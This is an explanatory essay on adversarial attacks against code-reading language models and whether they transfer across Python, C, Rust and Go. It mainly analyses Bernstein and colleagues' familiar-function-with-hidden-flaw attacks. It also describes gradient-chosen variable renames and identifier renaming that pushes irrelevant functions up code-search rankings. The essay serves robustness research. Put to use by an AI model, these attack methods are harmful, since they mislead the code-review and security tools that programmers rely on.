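# Do adversarial attacks on code models transfer across programming languages, and what would that show about learned semantics?

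## What does it mean to fool a code model, and what does translation change?

A code model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, that reads or writes program code. Programmers use such models to draft functions, review changes and look for security holes. Researchers test how well a model understands code by giving it narrower tasks. In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. In summarisation, it describes a function in a sentence or suggests a name for it from its body alone. In code search, it ranks functions by how well they match a query in plain English. In vulnerability detection, it classifies a function as safe or unsafe.

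A model can do well on all of these and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes them as test inputs that stay similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In code, every altered character is visible, as *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) points out. Researchers therefore usually require that the edit preserve the program's behaviour. For example, they might replace `x > 0` with `0 < x`, or rename a variable everywhere it occurs.

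Researchers differ in how strictly they require an edit to preserve a program's behaviour. In one example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a network called code2seq correctly named a Java method `indexOfTarget`, but its answer changed to `search` after the researchers added two lines that print progress messages. The example is imperfect because `search` is a tolerable name for a method that looks for an item in a list, and the edited program prints "Found", which the original did not. Other attacks drop the requirement altogether. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) allows an edit to add or remove a bracket or operator, as a typing mistake might, so the edited program may not run.

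### One function in two languages

The function below counts the vowels in a piece of text. In Python:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiouAEIOU":
            total += 1
    return total
```

And in Go, a language from Google that programmers often use for server software:

```go
import "strings"

func count_vowels(text string) int {
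    total := 0
    for _, letter := range text {
        if strings.ContainsRune("aeiouAEIOU", letter) {
            total += 1
        }
    }
    return total
}
```

Given the word "guava", both return 3.

In the function's first line, `def` becomes `func`, and Go also requires the types: `text` is a string and the result is an integer. The names `count_vowels` and `text` stay the same. (A Go programmer would more likely write `countVowels`, but the compiler accepts either.) On the next line, `=` becomes `:=`, which introduces a new variable in Go. The loop line looks quite different but still goes through the characters one by one. Go's version also supplies each character's position, which the underscore discards. The test inside the loop changes from Python's `in` operator to a library function call, with the same string of ten vowels. `total += 1` and `return total` are identical in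 both.

The two languages also mark the end of the loop differently. Go uses a closing brace, and indentation only helps readers. Python uses indentation, and the *Lexical analysis* chapter of its reference manual lists changes of indentation as tokens, alongside identifiers, keywords, literals and operators. Even a word that appears in both languages, such as `range`, can have a different status in each. Go's specification reserves it as a keyword, while in Python it is the ordinary name of a built-in function.

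The word "code" covers several layers, and translation affects them differently. Surface syntax is the written form of a program, meaning its keywords, punctuation, layout and names. Identifiers, the names a programmer chose for variables and functions, are part of the surface, but the language does not dictate them, so a translator can carry them over unchanged. Control flow is the order in which the steps run, here a loop with a test inside it. Much of it is visible in the program's syntax tree, a standard data structure in which the inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and conditions and the leaves hold names and constants. The trees of the two functions differ in detail (Go's includes types and a library call) but have the same overall structure. The algorithm is the method, here going through the text once and keeping a running count. Execution semantics is what the program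 computes when it runs, here 3 for "guava" and 0 for "rhythm".

Different algorithms can produce the same result. A function that deletes everything except the vowels and measures the length of what remains would also return 3 for "guava". In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functionality", the mapping from inputs to outputs, including effects on the outside world, from a stricter notion of behaviour that also covers the program's internal operations, data flow and control flow. Renaming a variable preserves both, while replacing the algorithm preserves only the functionality.

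Translation can also change behavior that looks like pure logic. Python's integers grow as large as memory allows, while Go's `int` has a fixed size, so a function that multiplies large numbers can return different results in the two languages. Other traps exist in only one language. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) tested whether models can tell that a slightly edited copy of a program still behaves like the original. Manual analysis of the wrong answers traced 37 of them to rules specific to C, chiefly the operators `++` and `--`. In C, `b = a++` stores the old value of `a` in `b` and then raises `a` by one. Python has no such operator, and Go permits `a++` only as a statement on its own. A translator therefore has to write out the two steps separately, which removes much of the difficulty.

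### Two opposite errors

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that image classifiers are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that are relevant. Both faults also occur in code models.

An oversensitivity error occurs when an edit changes the model's prediction but not the program's behaviour. The classic case comes from Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. They tested code2vec, a small network that predicts the names of Java methods. Given a method that sorts an array, it predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the method still sorted arrays, but the network predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. They found the new name by using the network's gradients, which show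 how its output responds to each change of input, to push it towards the prediction they wanted.

Whether a changed answer counts as an error depends on the task. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper, and it described a Minesweeper game. When the names were replaced by neutral ones, it gave only a line-by-line account of a grid and its neighbouring cells. That summary is less informative but not false, and a human reader might not have done much better. Programmers also use names as clues, and misleading names confuse them. In output prediction, however, the correct answer stays the same, because a program returns the same value whatever its variables are called. Yet when Le and colleagues removed the informative names from a set of competition programs, the share of outputs predicted correctly at the first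 attempt fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. A drop in output prediction is therefore much better evidence that a model relies on names than a drop in the quality of its summaries.

In an undersensitivity error, by contrast, the edit changes what the code computes but the model's answer stays the same. If the lower-case `u` is deleted from the string of vowels in the function above, the function returns 2 for "guava" instead of 3. A model that still answers 3 has treated the function as the vowel counter it resembles. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) built a family of attacks on errors of this kind. They report one for a one-line vowel test with the same letter missing. Models such as GPT-4o took it for a complete vowel test, and replacing the meaningful names with random ones did not fix the error.

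The right answer in such a test is what the altered code does, even if the programmer probably meant something else or vowel tests usually behave differently. A reviewer could helpfully point out that someone forgot the `u`, but if the question is what the function returns for "u", the answer is still "false". NIST's description of adversarial examples does not quite fit this case, because the model's prediction stayed the same when it should have changed. The broader definition, an input changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, covers both this error and a prediction that changes when it should not.

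Undersensitivity also occurs in summaries. In one case from *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), an edit reversed a check on the length of a list, but the model's summary still described the original check that the length was greater than 1.

Much of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced, but Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found both errors in a group of eight models that included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1-Pro. The task was to write tests that a given program would pass. One program read a number n and then n strings, and printed how many of the strings were distinct. The researchers changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that the loop skipped the last string. GPT-5.2, given only the changed version, wrote a test with ten different strings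 and an expected result of 10, but the program printed 9. When the researchers went back to the original program and added an `else` branch that does nothing, a fifth of the model's new tests failed.

Across all the programs, which were in Java and Python, 66.5% of the tests passed after edits that changed behaviour and 79% after edits that did not, against 100% for the untouched originals. Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests had all passed. A second set written for the same untouched programs might also have scored below 100%, so the harmless edits may account for less than the full 21-point drop. Of the 23,977 tests that failed after behaviour-changing edits, more than 99% passed on the original programs, which the models were no longer being shown. Perhaps the models took the edits for bugs and tested for the intended behaviour. That would be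 reasonable in ordinary software work, but the instructions asked for tests that pass on the code supplied.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed for image classifiers that defences against oversensitivity can make undersensitivity worse, because a network that has learned to ignore small changes also ignores the small changes that matter. Code models may or may not face the same tradeoff, but a model whose output stays the same when variables are renamed could still be ignoring the program's logic.

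### Checking an edit by running the program

Altered code is easier to check than altered pictures or prose, because a researcher can run the original and altered programs on the same inputs and compare the results. With an altered photograph, someone has to look at it to decide whether it still shows a cat. Running the programs also establishes the correct answer to an undersensitivity test. The same method works across languages. The Python and Go functions above should agree on every word in a dictionary, and if they do not, the translation is wrong.

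Matching outputs on a finite set of inputs is evidence that two programs are equivalent, but not proof, because the set can miss an input on which they differ. *EquiBench* (2025), a collection of program pairs for testing whether models can recognise equivalence, acknowledges that some of its labels may be wrong because programming contests accept solutions after a limited number of tests. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) mentions this classical result before giving models that same task.

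Careless edits cause more trouble in practice than the undecidability of program equivalence. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving edits from four earlier publications, applied them to functions from a vulnerability-detection dataset and inspected up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 edits changed what the code did. A model that changes its answer after such an edit may be right to do so. Renaming variables is among the safer edits, which may be part of why 25 of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed used it. Even so, Shen and colleagues had to exclude programs in which a name can affect run-time behaviour.

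With a checked edit and a checked translation, the vowel function can be used to test what a model's mistake depends on. In the version without the `u`, a model wrongly answers 3 for "guava". Rewriting that version in Go with the same gap changes the keywords and layout but keeps the names, the nearly complete string of vowels, the loop, the algorithm and the correct answer, 2. If the model outputs 3 again, Python's `def` and indentation were not needed for the mistake, but anything the translation kept might have been. If it outputs 2, the mistake probably depended on something in the Python version's written form.

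## What counts as transfer across languages, and how can it be measured?

A researcher could translate the Python function with the missing `u` into Go and check whether it still fools the model. If it does, that is example transfer, in which an adversarial program that fools a model in one language still fools the same model after translation into another. A researcher could instead run the procedure that found the Python function from scratch on Go code. If it finds Go programs that fool the model, that is method transfer, even if those programs have nothing in common with the Python ones.

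Suppose an attack searches for variable names that make a model misjudge a function, and it succeeds in both Java and Python, but with different names on different functions. The model is then vulnerable to renaming attacks in both languages, which matters to anyone who relies on it. But no individual mistake has transferred, and the two weaknesses could have separate causes. Example transfer is better evidence of what a mistake depends on, but it takes more work because someone has to translate each attacked program without losing the flaw. That is probably why most published experiments study method transfer.

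### One word for several things

In most research on adversarial examples, "transfer" means that "the same adversarial example fools more than one model", as Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues put it in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) uses this definition and tests whether programs altered to fool one of five comment-writing models also fool the other four. Yefet and colleagues also looked at transfer "across examples", where the same piece of dead code (code with no effect on the result) fools the same model when inserted into a different program. Researchers who work on images call this a "universal perturbation".

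Some papers describe an attack as transferring across programming languages when it was run separately in each one. Jha and Reddy claim "transferability" across tasks and languages, but they ran their attack anew on each dataset, for example on Python, Java and PHP functions for summarisation, which makes it method transfer. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in three ways. Its attack renames the identifiers in an irrelevant function so that a code-search model ranks it highly for a chosen query. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the finished functions on other models, and then on paraphrases of the query. For "transfer across languages", they took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, and ran the renaming search separately on the solutions in each language. They did not test whether changes found in one language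 also work in another. Because the dataset has matching solutions in all five languages, they could have done so by putting the names found for a Python solution into its Go counterpart.

Bernstein and colleagues call their attacks "transferable" across models and "universal" across programming languages, but elsewhere in the paper they use "universal" to mean that a flawed function built for one host program also works in another. Their finished attacks were translated between languages, so the experiment concerns example transfer.

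### Defining the rate

The transfer rate from language A to language B can be defined as follows: among the programs that fool the model in A and whose control program it reads correctly in B, the share that still fool it in B. As a conditional probability, it is

P(fooled in B | fooled in A, control correct in B).

A control program has the same added code as the attacked program but lacks the misleading change. Bernstein and colleagues add a well-known function with a small flaw to a host program, along with a condition that depends on the function's result. Their control contains the same function without the flaw, inserted so that the host program behaves as it did before. If a model handles the control but not the attacked version, the extra code alone did not cause the mistake. An attack that only renames variables adds no code, so the original program can serve as the control.

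The control has to be in language B because the model may be bad at B. If B is C, for example, a model that could not handle C at all would get nearly every attacked program wrong, and without controls that would look like almost perfect transfer. Work on images follows a similar rule. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer between five image classifiers on 100 pictures that all five had classified correctly, because a model's error on an attacked picture is little evidence of transfer if the model could not recognise the original.

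The transfer rate also depends on what counts as fooling the model. Liu and colleagues separate attacks that aim for any wrong label from those that aim for a particular one, and they measure transfer differently for each. In the missing-vowel example, the expected mistake is to answer 3 for "guava". If the model answers 4 in Go, it has made a different mistake. Counting only the expected wrong answer gives a lower transfer rate that is easier to interpret.

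Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which is why Bernstein and colleagues asked each model ten times. Some programs that cause an error once will therefore not cause it again, even without translation. The right benchmark for transfer is a second run in the original language. If only 90% of the programs cause an error again in Python, a transfer rate of 80% to C is close to the most anyone could expect.

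### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher attacks 100 Python programs. The model handles all their controls correctly but gets 60 of the attacked versions wrong. The researcher then translates all 100 attacked versions and their controls into C.

| Result in Python | Programs | Correct C control | Fool the model in C | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the model | 60 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
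| Did not fool it | 40 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Together | 100 | 82 | 48 | 59% |

The transfer rate is 80%. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because an attack that works on most C programs will have a high transfer rate whatever happened in Python. But attacks that failed in Python worked in C only 25% of the time (second row), so the Python result is a good guide to the C result. Some property of the individual program survived the translation and makes the program misleading to the model in both languages.

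The pooled rate of 48 out of 82 cannot show whether success in Python predicts success in C. The 48 programs that fooled the model in C could have included 29 of the 50 that fooled it in Python and 19 of the 32 that did not, or 58% and 59%. C would be just as vulnerable overall, but knowing which programs had worked in Python would not help predict which would work in C. That pattern would fit a model with separate weaknesses in the two languages, or one so easily confused by the added code that the details of the program hardly matter.

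With groups of 50 and 32, a gap of 55 points is much too large to be due to chance if the programs are independent, but often they are not. Bernstein and colleagues put ten flawed functions into each of 50 host programs, which makes 500 combinations but only ten flaws. If two of the ten translate badly, a fifth of the results change together.

Experiments often leave out the second row, the failed attacks. Wang and colleagues report "precision", the share of attacks successful on the model used to build them that also worked on another model. It is a conditional rate like the transfer rate, but across models instead of languages. Whenever their search failed to raise a function's similarity to the query, however, they put the original function back, so the data don't include the failed attacks needed for comparison. They also report how strongly the size of an attack's effect on one model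 correlates with its size on another. This correlation can replace the gap when nearly every attack succeeds, and it could be calculated the same way for two languages.

### What else could produce the result

Weaker skill in B is the easiest problem to detect. The three models in Bernstein and colleagues' experiments correctly predicted the output of the untouched host programs 89.1% of the time in Python and 70.9% in C. Part of the difference may come from selection, because the researchers had already dropped Python programs that the models could not solve. Controls deal with most of this problem, but a model can pass a control by recognising a familiar function without following its steps. A model that can trace the steps in Python but not in C might rely on recognition only in C. Detecting that would require a further control, with an unfamiliar function of similar difficulty.

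Names can make transfer look more significant than it is. If a translator keeps the name `count_vowels` and the model bases its answer on that name, the same mistake will appear in both languages, but this won't be evidence that the model recognised the algorithm. Repeating the test with random names in both languages would control for this. When the attack itself consists of a name, though, adapting that name to the new language's conventions changes the attack.

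Even an unchanged name may reach the model as different tokens. Tokens are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and some vocabularies join a name to whatever comes before it. In OASIS, one of the code-search models that Wang and colleagues attacked, a variable `x` can form one token with a space before it and a different token with a plus sign before it. Languages differ in what they put before a name. PHP variables start with a dollar sign, and C often puts an asterisk before a pointer. An attack tuned to exact tokens, such as renaming `array` to `ttypes`, could therefore fail in a new language for reasons unrelated to the program's meaning. The effect may be small, since Wang and colleagues' attacks carried over between models with very different vocabularies.

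Some edits have no natural equivalent in the other language. One of Bernstein and colleagues' flawed functions, which computes powers, contains this line of Python:

```python
base %= mod if mod else base
```

The Python line `base %= mod if mod else base` replaces `base` with its remainder after division by `mod`. If `mod` is missing, it divides `base` by itself and sets it to the remainder, 0, although the line looks as if it would leave `base` unchanged. C has a similar one-line form, so a C translation could be just as misleading. Go has no conditional expressions, so the translator has to write two branches, and few readers would miss the error in the second, `base %= base`. If the model gets the Go version right, the translation may have exposed the flaw.

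Rust presents a more severe case. Its ownership rules give each value one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects ordinary code that uses a value after the program has released its memory. C allows that mistake, and many security holes depend on it. A translator can reproduce it in Rust only by marking the code `unsafe`, which is an obvious warning to any reader. Researchers have to leave such programs out and should report how many, because the remaining programs are the ones that translate easily.

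### Why the translations have to be run

The most serious problem is a translation that removes the flaw without anyone noticing. Suppose the translator puts the missing `u` back. The Go program then returns 3 for "guava", and a model that answers 3 has read it correctly. But a researcher who still expects 2, because the Python version returned 2, will wrongly record that the attack transferred.

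A language model used as the translator is especially likely to change a program's behaviour, because it can make the same mistake that the attack exploits. Bernstein and colleagues asked models to rewrite programs in a different style without changing what they did. Rewrites of the control programs kept the original behaviour 84.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for programs with a flawed function. These rewrites stayed within Python, but translation gives a model at least as many chances to write what it expects to see instead of what is there.

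*When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well code keeps its security properties when language models translate it. Five models translated 720 files, 480 with a patched vulnerability and 240 with an unpatched one, from Java and PHP into Python and Go, and from C and C++ into Rust, producing 6,000 translations. On average, 63.3% of the translations did the same job as the original. After translation, 36.9% of the patched files had a vulnerability. The rate ranged from 28.6% for Qwen2.5-Max to 45.0% for GPT-4o mini. In some translations from Java, the model replaced a safe database query with one built by joining pieces of text, which lets an attacker insert commands.

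Of the files with a vulnerability, 65.4% still had it after translation, but only 54.5% did when the translation was from C and C++ into Rust. Similar results in a transfer experiment would mean that about a third of the attacks had disappeared before the test began, while more than a third of the controls had acquired flaws. The comparison is loose because most of these files were 500 to 1,600 tokens long, much longer than a vowel counter, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may well translate better, though they could still tend to repair familiar functions.

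Chang and colleagues had security researchers judge the translations by reading the code, not running it. Two reviewers examined each translation independently, and a third settled disagreements. Less thorough reading is a weak check. When 30 developers judged eight translations each, they were right 49.6% of the time on average, and the senior developers among them reached 67.2%. Four tools for finding vulnerabilities also did poorly on a sample of 60 translations.

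Small self-contained functions are much easier to run than files from large projects, so a transfer experiment that uses them has less reason to judge equivalence by inspection. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) counts an edited program as equivalent if every test in the project's suite gives the same outcome as before. That standard also suits translations, because a faithful translation of a flawed program has to fail where the original fails. The controls need the same check as the attacked programs. The flawed function and the sound one must also still return different results on the input that the question uses, or the translated program no longer contains the trap.

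## Does an attack found in Python still work in C, Rust and Go?

Bernstein and colleagues took flawed functions that fooled three language models in Python, rewrote them in C, Rust and Go, and found that the same models still misread most of them. We know of no other published experiment that translated finished attacks on code models and retested them. The researchers posted the paper in August 2025, revised it in December and presented it in 2026 at NDSS, a computer-security conference.

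Each attack uses a well-known algorithm with a small change. One example finds the n-th prime but subtracts 1 before returning it, so for n = 5 it returns 10. A model that recognises the function and doesn't follow it to the last line will make an undersensitivity error and answer 11, the fifth prime.

### Ten functions in fifty programs

GPT-4o produced the altered functions in Python, and the researchers used the first ten that worked. They also had language models write 50 Python functions to serve as hosts, for tasks such as data validation, arithmetic and text processing. They inserted each altered function into every host, and a model that misread the function would also predict the wrong output for the whole program.

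GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the outputs. Each was given all 500 combinations ten times, so a full set for one language has 15,000 answers. The models could reason in writing before they answered, and another language model then extracted the final answer from the text. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the program returned when run. The control programs contained the same ten functions without the flaw.

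For the other three languages, the researchers translated the ten functions by hand, keeping the logic and the flaw but using constructs natural to each language. Where the Python version checked whether a character occurs in a string, a translation might use an array of characters or a `switch` statement, which lists the possible cases one by one. The surface syntax changed by more than a few keywords. The researchers also report how well the models read the host programs in each language, so they must have had versions of those programs in each one, but the August 2025 version of the paper doesn't explain how they made them.

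Scoring against the program's real output also guards against translations that accidentally repair a flaw, because losing the flaw then makes the attack look weaker in the new language, not stronger. Bernstein and colleagues say they score this way by default in all experiments and mention no exception for the translations.

### Accuracy in four languages

The table shows how often the models predicted the output correctly, averaged over all three.

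| Language | Host program alone | Control | Altered | Drop from control to altered | Share of the Python drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% | 69.6 points | 100% |
| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% | 54.9 points | 79% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% | 59.6 points | 86% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% | 57.2 points | 82% |

Between 79% and 86% of the drop in accuracy seen in Python remains after the programs are translated into C, Rust and Go. The models got about 79% of the controls right in each of these languages, so the added code can't explain why they got only about a fifth of the altered programs right.

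Comparing drops in percentage points slightly understates how much of the effect remains in C, Rust and Go, because the models' control accuracy is lower in those languages. Relative to control accuracy, the flaws reduce accuracy by 81% in Python, 69% in C, 76% in Rust and 72% in Go.

The results for individual models vary more. Each cell below gives accuracy on the controls, then on the altered programs, with the drop in brackets.

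| Model | Python | C | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.5% → 8.9% (84.6) | 74.6% → 21.7% (52.9) | 83.3% → 12.1% (71.2) | 83.1% → 24.1% (59.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% → 17.1% (60.1) | 80.3% → 25.9% (54.4) | 78.4% → 9.2% (69.2) | 78.6% → 14.6% (64.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% → 24.1% (64.1) | 83.5% → 26.1% (57.4) | 75.1% → 36.4% (38.7) | 75.3% → 26.7% (48.6) |

GPT-4o has by far the largest drop in Python, but the researchers picked the ten functions because they fooled GPT-4o in Python. Items picked for an extreme result on one test tend to give less extreme results on the next. Some of the difference between GPT-4o's 84.6-point drop in Python and its 52.9-point drop in C would probably have appeared after any change to the programs, even within Python.

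Claude and Gemini were not used in the selection, so their results better indicate the effect of translation. Averaged over those two models, the drop is 62.1 points in Python, 55.9 in C, about 54 in Rust and 56.3 in Go, so 87% to 91% of the Python drop remains after translation. But Claude's drop was larger in Rust and Go than in Python, while Gemini's shrank to 38.7 points in Rust. There is no obvious reason for this difference, though with only ten functions, a few translations that Gemini happened to handle well could explain it.

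### From averages to single programs

Bernstein and colleagues published averages, not results for matched programs, so nobody can calculate the transfer rate from them. The averages do imply a minimum rate, because errors were so common in every language that many must have occurred on the same programs.

In the case of C, the models got 83.3% of the altered programs wrong in Python and 79.5% of the controls right in C. Even if those two groups overlap as little as possible, they share 62.8% of all cases, which are the ones that the transfer rate counts. The models answered 24.6% of the altered C programs correctly. In the worst case for transfer, all of those correct answers fall inside the shared 62.8%, and the rest of it still consists of errors:

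transfer rate to C ≥ 1 − 24.6 / (83.3 + 79.5 − 100) ≈ 61%

The same calculation gives at least 69% for Rust and 65% for Go. It assumes that the researchers used the same 500 combinations in every language, and it counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack, even one that the flaw doesn't explain. The true rates are probably higher, since these minimums require an unusual arrangement of the errors.

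The comparison with failed attacks is missing too. In Python, the models read 16.7% of the altered programs correctly. The published averages would be the same whether the models misread all of those programs in C or none of them. Most attacks that worked in Python also worked in the other languages, but it remains unclear whether an attack's success on a program in Python helps predict its success on the same program in C. The raw answers from the study could settle this without a new experiment.

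### Random names

A name like `nth_prime` indicates what the function should return, so the models might simply have relied on the names. To test this, Bernstein and colleagues replaced every identifier in the Python versions of the familiar functions with a random string and measured accuracy again.

| | Control | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 95.2% | 11.7% | 83.5 points |
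| Random names | 87.6% | 18.9% | 68.7 points |

The authors label the figures for the altered programs "attack success rate", but 11.7% can't be the rate at which the attack succeeded, because the rest of the paper shows the models getting more than 80% of the altered Python programs wrong. Elsewhere the authors define the success rate as the share of a model's answers that match the program's real output, which fits these figures. So the models did slightly better on the altered programs once the names were gone, and slightly worse on the controls.

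About 82% of the drop remained, so names contributed to the mistake but can't account for most of it. The starting figures of 95.2% and 11.7% match neither the three-model average nor any single model in the main results, so this test probably used different models or programs. Random names also leave some clues in place, such as the string of vowels in a vowel test and the names of Python's built-in functions, which have to stay the same.

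The August 2025 paper reports no test that changed both the names and the language at once, so its results don't show that neither matters much. Changing the names left 82% of the drop and changing the language left 79% to 86%, but two clues that can replace each other would also produce these results. Suppose a model can recognise an algorithm either from its name or from the way Python programmers usually write it. The model could then rely on the Python phrasing when the names are random, and on the name when the code is translated, provided the translators kept it, which seems likely but which the paper doesn't state. Removing both clues might therefore have a large effect even though removing either one has little.

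The missing test would use the C, Rust and Go versions with random names. If the models still got only about a fifth of those programs right, neither the original names nor the Python phrasing would be necessary for the mistake, and the claim that the weakness is "semantic, not syntactic" would have much better support. If accuracy rose close to the level of the controls, that would show that the original names caused much of the failure on the translated programs.

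### Warnings and reasoning models

A model might also answer 11 for the altered prime function because it treats the subtraction as a mistake and reports what the programmer meant. A test by Bernstein and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They put a warning before the Python programs that language models sometimes overlook bugs in familiar code. The warning gave an example in which a check for odd numbers had become a check for even ones, and told the model to examine all code critically and return the accurate output.

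Average accuracy on the altered programs was 16.7% both with and without the warning. GPT-4o went from 8.9% to 8.3%, Claude from 17.1% to 14.8% and Gemini from 24.1% to 27.0%. Average accuracy on the controls rose from 86.3% to 88.8%, so the warning didn't make the models worse at handling sound code. A model that had understood the task as guessing the programmer's intention should have changed its answers once warned about the trap.

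The paper concludes that the bias lies deep in the models and isn't a failure to follow instructions. That may be right, but the result also fits a more ordinary explanation, which is that a model can accept the warning and still not work through the function line by line, either because it doesn't do so reliably or because the function already looks correct to it. In that case, models that spend more effort on each step should do better.

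The attacks transfer to some extent. In exploratory tests, Bernstein and colleagues tried the altered functions on three reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the functions that had fooled the older three models did not fool OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few still worked, most strikingly the power function with the line `base %= mod if mod else base`. With that line in a host program, the models' accuracy fell from 100% to 13% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 20%, and Claude Opus 4.1 never got it right.

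The researchers tried the same one-line form by hand in other functions but found none where it worked. The line therefore seems to mislead the models only inside a well-known algorithm, at a point where a harmless step would normally appear. This is good evidence for template recognition, in which a model identifies code as a known algorithm and answers on that basis without checking the steps. However, the evidence comes from a single function and an informal search.

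The best-documented flaw that fools reasoning models in Python might not fool them in Go, where the error is much easier to see. This makes it an awkward example for testing whether attacks transfer between languages.

Bernstein and colleagues report a broader result on their conference slides, where three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude 4 model that appears to be running with extended thinking) scored 97.8% on unmodified programs and 29.0% on altered ones. The three older models scored 14.0% in the same comparison. According to the slides, attacks made with basic models "struggle to deceive" reasoning models, while attacks made with reasoning models such as o3 fool both kinds. These figures can't be compared with the translation results because they apparently come from a different set of altered functions and the slides include no controls for them.

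The slides also list results for C, Rust and Go, but these are averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither the slides nor the August 2025 paper reports a reasoning model's accuracy on translated functions. In the abstract of the December revision, Bernstein and colleagues claim that the attacks work against "basic and reasoning models" and that they work across the four languages. Both claims can be true even if nobody has tested a reasoning model on a translated attack.

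### How much ten functions can show

The experiment produced thousands of answers per language, but they all depend on the same ten flaws. If one flaw had had no effect in C and the other nine had worked as well as in Python, average accuracy on the altered programs would have risen from 16.7% to about 23%, close to the 24.6% measured. In Rust and Go, accuracy rose by less than it would have if one flaw had stopped working. The large drop in accuracy in every language is convincing, but differences this small are very weak evidence for ranking the languages.

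The results also depend on the choice of algorithms. Bernstein and colleagues observed that altered prime tests and vowel tests easily mislead models, but altered functions that approximate π often don't. They suspect that the difference depends on how confidently a model identifies the algorithm, but they leave the question open. All ten of their functions had already fooled GPT-4o in Python, so the experiment could not have revealed a flaw that models notice in Python but might miss in C.

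The host programs were also selected in Python, where they had to reach 65% accuracy before an attack. The researchers can't have applied the same rule to Claude's results in C, which averaged 62.0%. Python therefore started with an advantage on the unmodified programs and probably on the controls, which makes its drop look larger and the share of it that remains after translation look smaller. Selecting the functions on GPT-4o in Python biases the comparison in the same direction. If selection were the only problem, 79% to 86% would be an underestimate of that share.

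Claude's result in C is also hard to explain. It read 62.0% of the host programs correctly, but 80.3% of the controls, which are the same programs with an added function. The addition should make the programs harder to read, or at best make no difference. The control score is higher than the score for the host alone in six of the twelve combinations of model and language, including all three in C. Most of those differences are small, but this one is 18 points. The paper doesn't discuss it, but the two scores may come from different sets of programs, or the added function may have made Claude work more carefully.

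The result depends on the baseline. On their slides, the researchers compare the altered programs with the unmodified hosts instead of with the controls. The drop is then 72.4 points in Python and 46.3 in C, so the C drop is 64% of the Python drop, compared with 81% for Rust and 87% for Go. The controls are the better baseline in principle, but until someone explains why they were easier than the hosts alone, the C figures deserve less trust than the others.

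C, Rust, Go and Python are also fairly similar for this purpose. All four are widely used, and programmers write standard algorithms in them with the same loops, conditions and assignments. The models have probably seen many versions of a function that checks for primes in each. A harder test would be a language that is rare in training data, or one such as Haskell, where programmers usually use recursion or operations on whole lists instead of loops.

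The researchers also tested JavaScript, in a different task. They translated their altered functions by hand and put them into web pages, where the function's result determined whether some irrelevant text, such as a pizza recipe, would appear. The models read the source code and summarised what a visitor would see. Their summaries were correct, leaving out the irrelevant text, for 65.5% of the control pages and 12.0% of the altered ones. GPT-4o fell from 70.8% to 5.6%, Claude from 65.2% to 14.5% and Gemini from 60.4% to 15.9%. JavaScript is no more unusual than Go, and the researchers had no Python version of this task for comparison. Still, the same kind of flaw misled the models in a fifth language, and in a task that didn't ask them to predict a return value.

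### Replications and newer models

No published study seems to have replicated the translation test. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, lists the attack in an online catalogue and notes that the findings "have not been independently verified". This may be standard wording for every entry, so it isn't much evidence that others have tried and failed to replicate them.

All three models in the translation test are old by autumn 2026 standards. The newest model on the conference slides is GPT-5, which the researchers tested inside coding tools, but they don't break down its results by language. Haroon and colleagues found undersensitivity errors in newer models, including GPT-5.2, but they didn't translate any altered programs between Java and Python.

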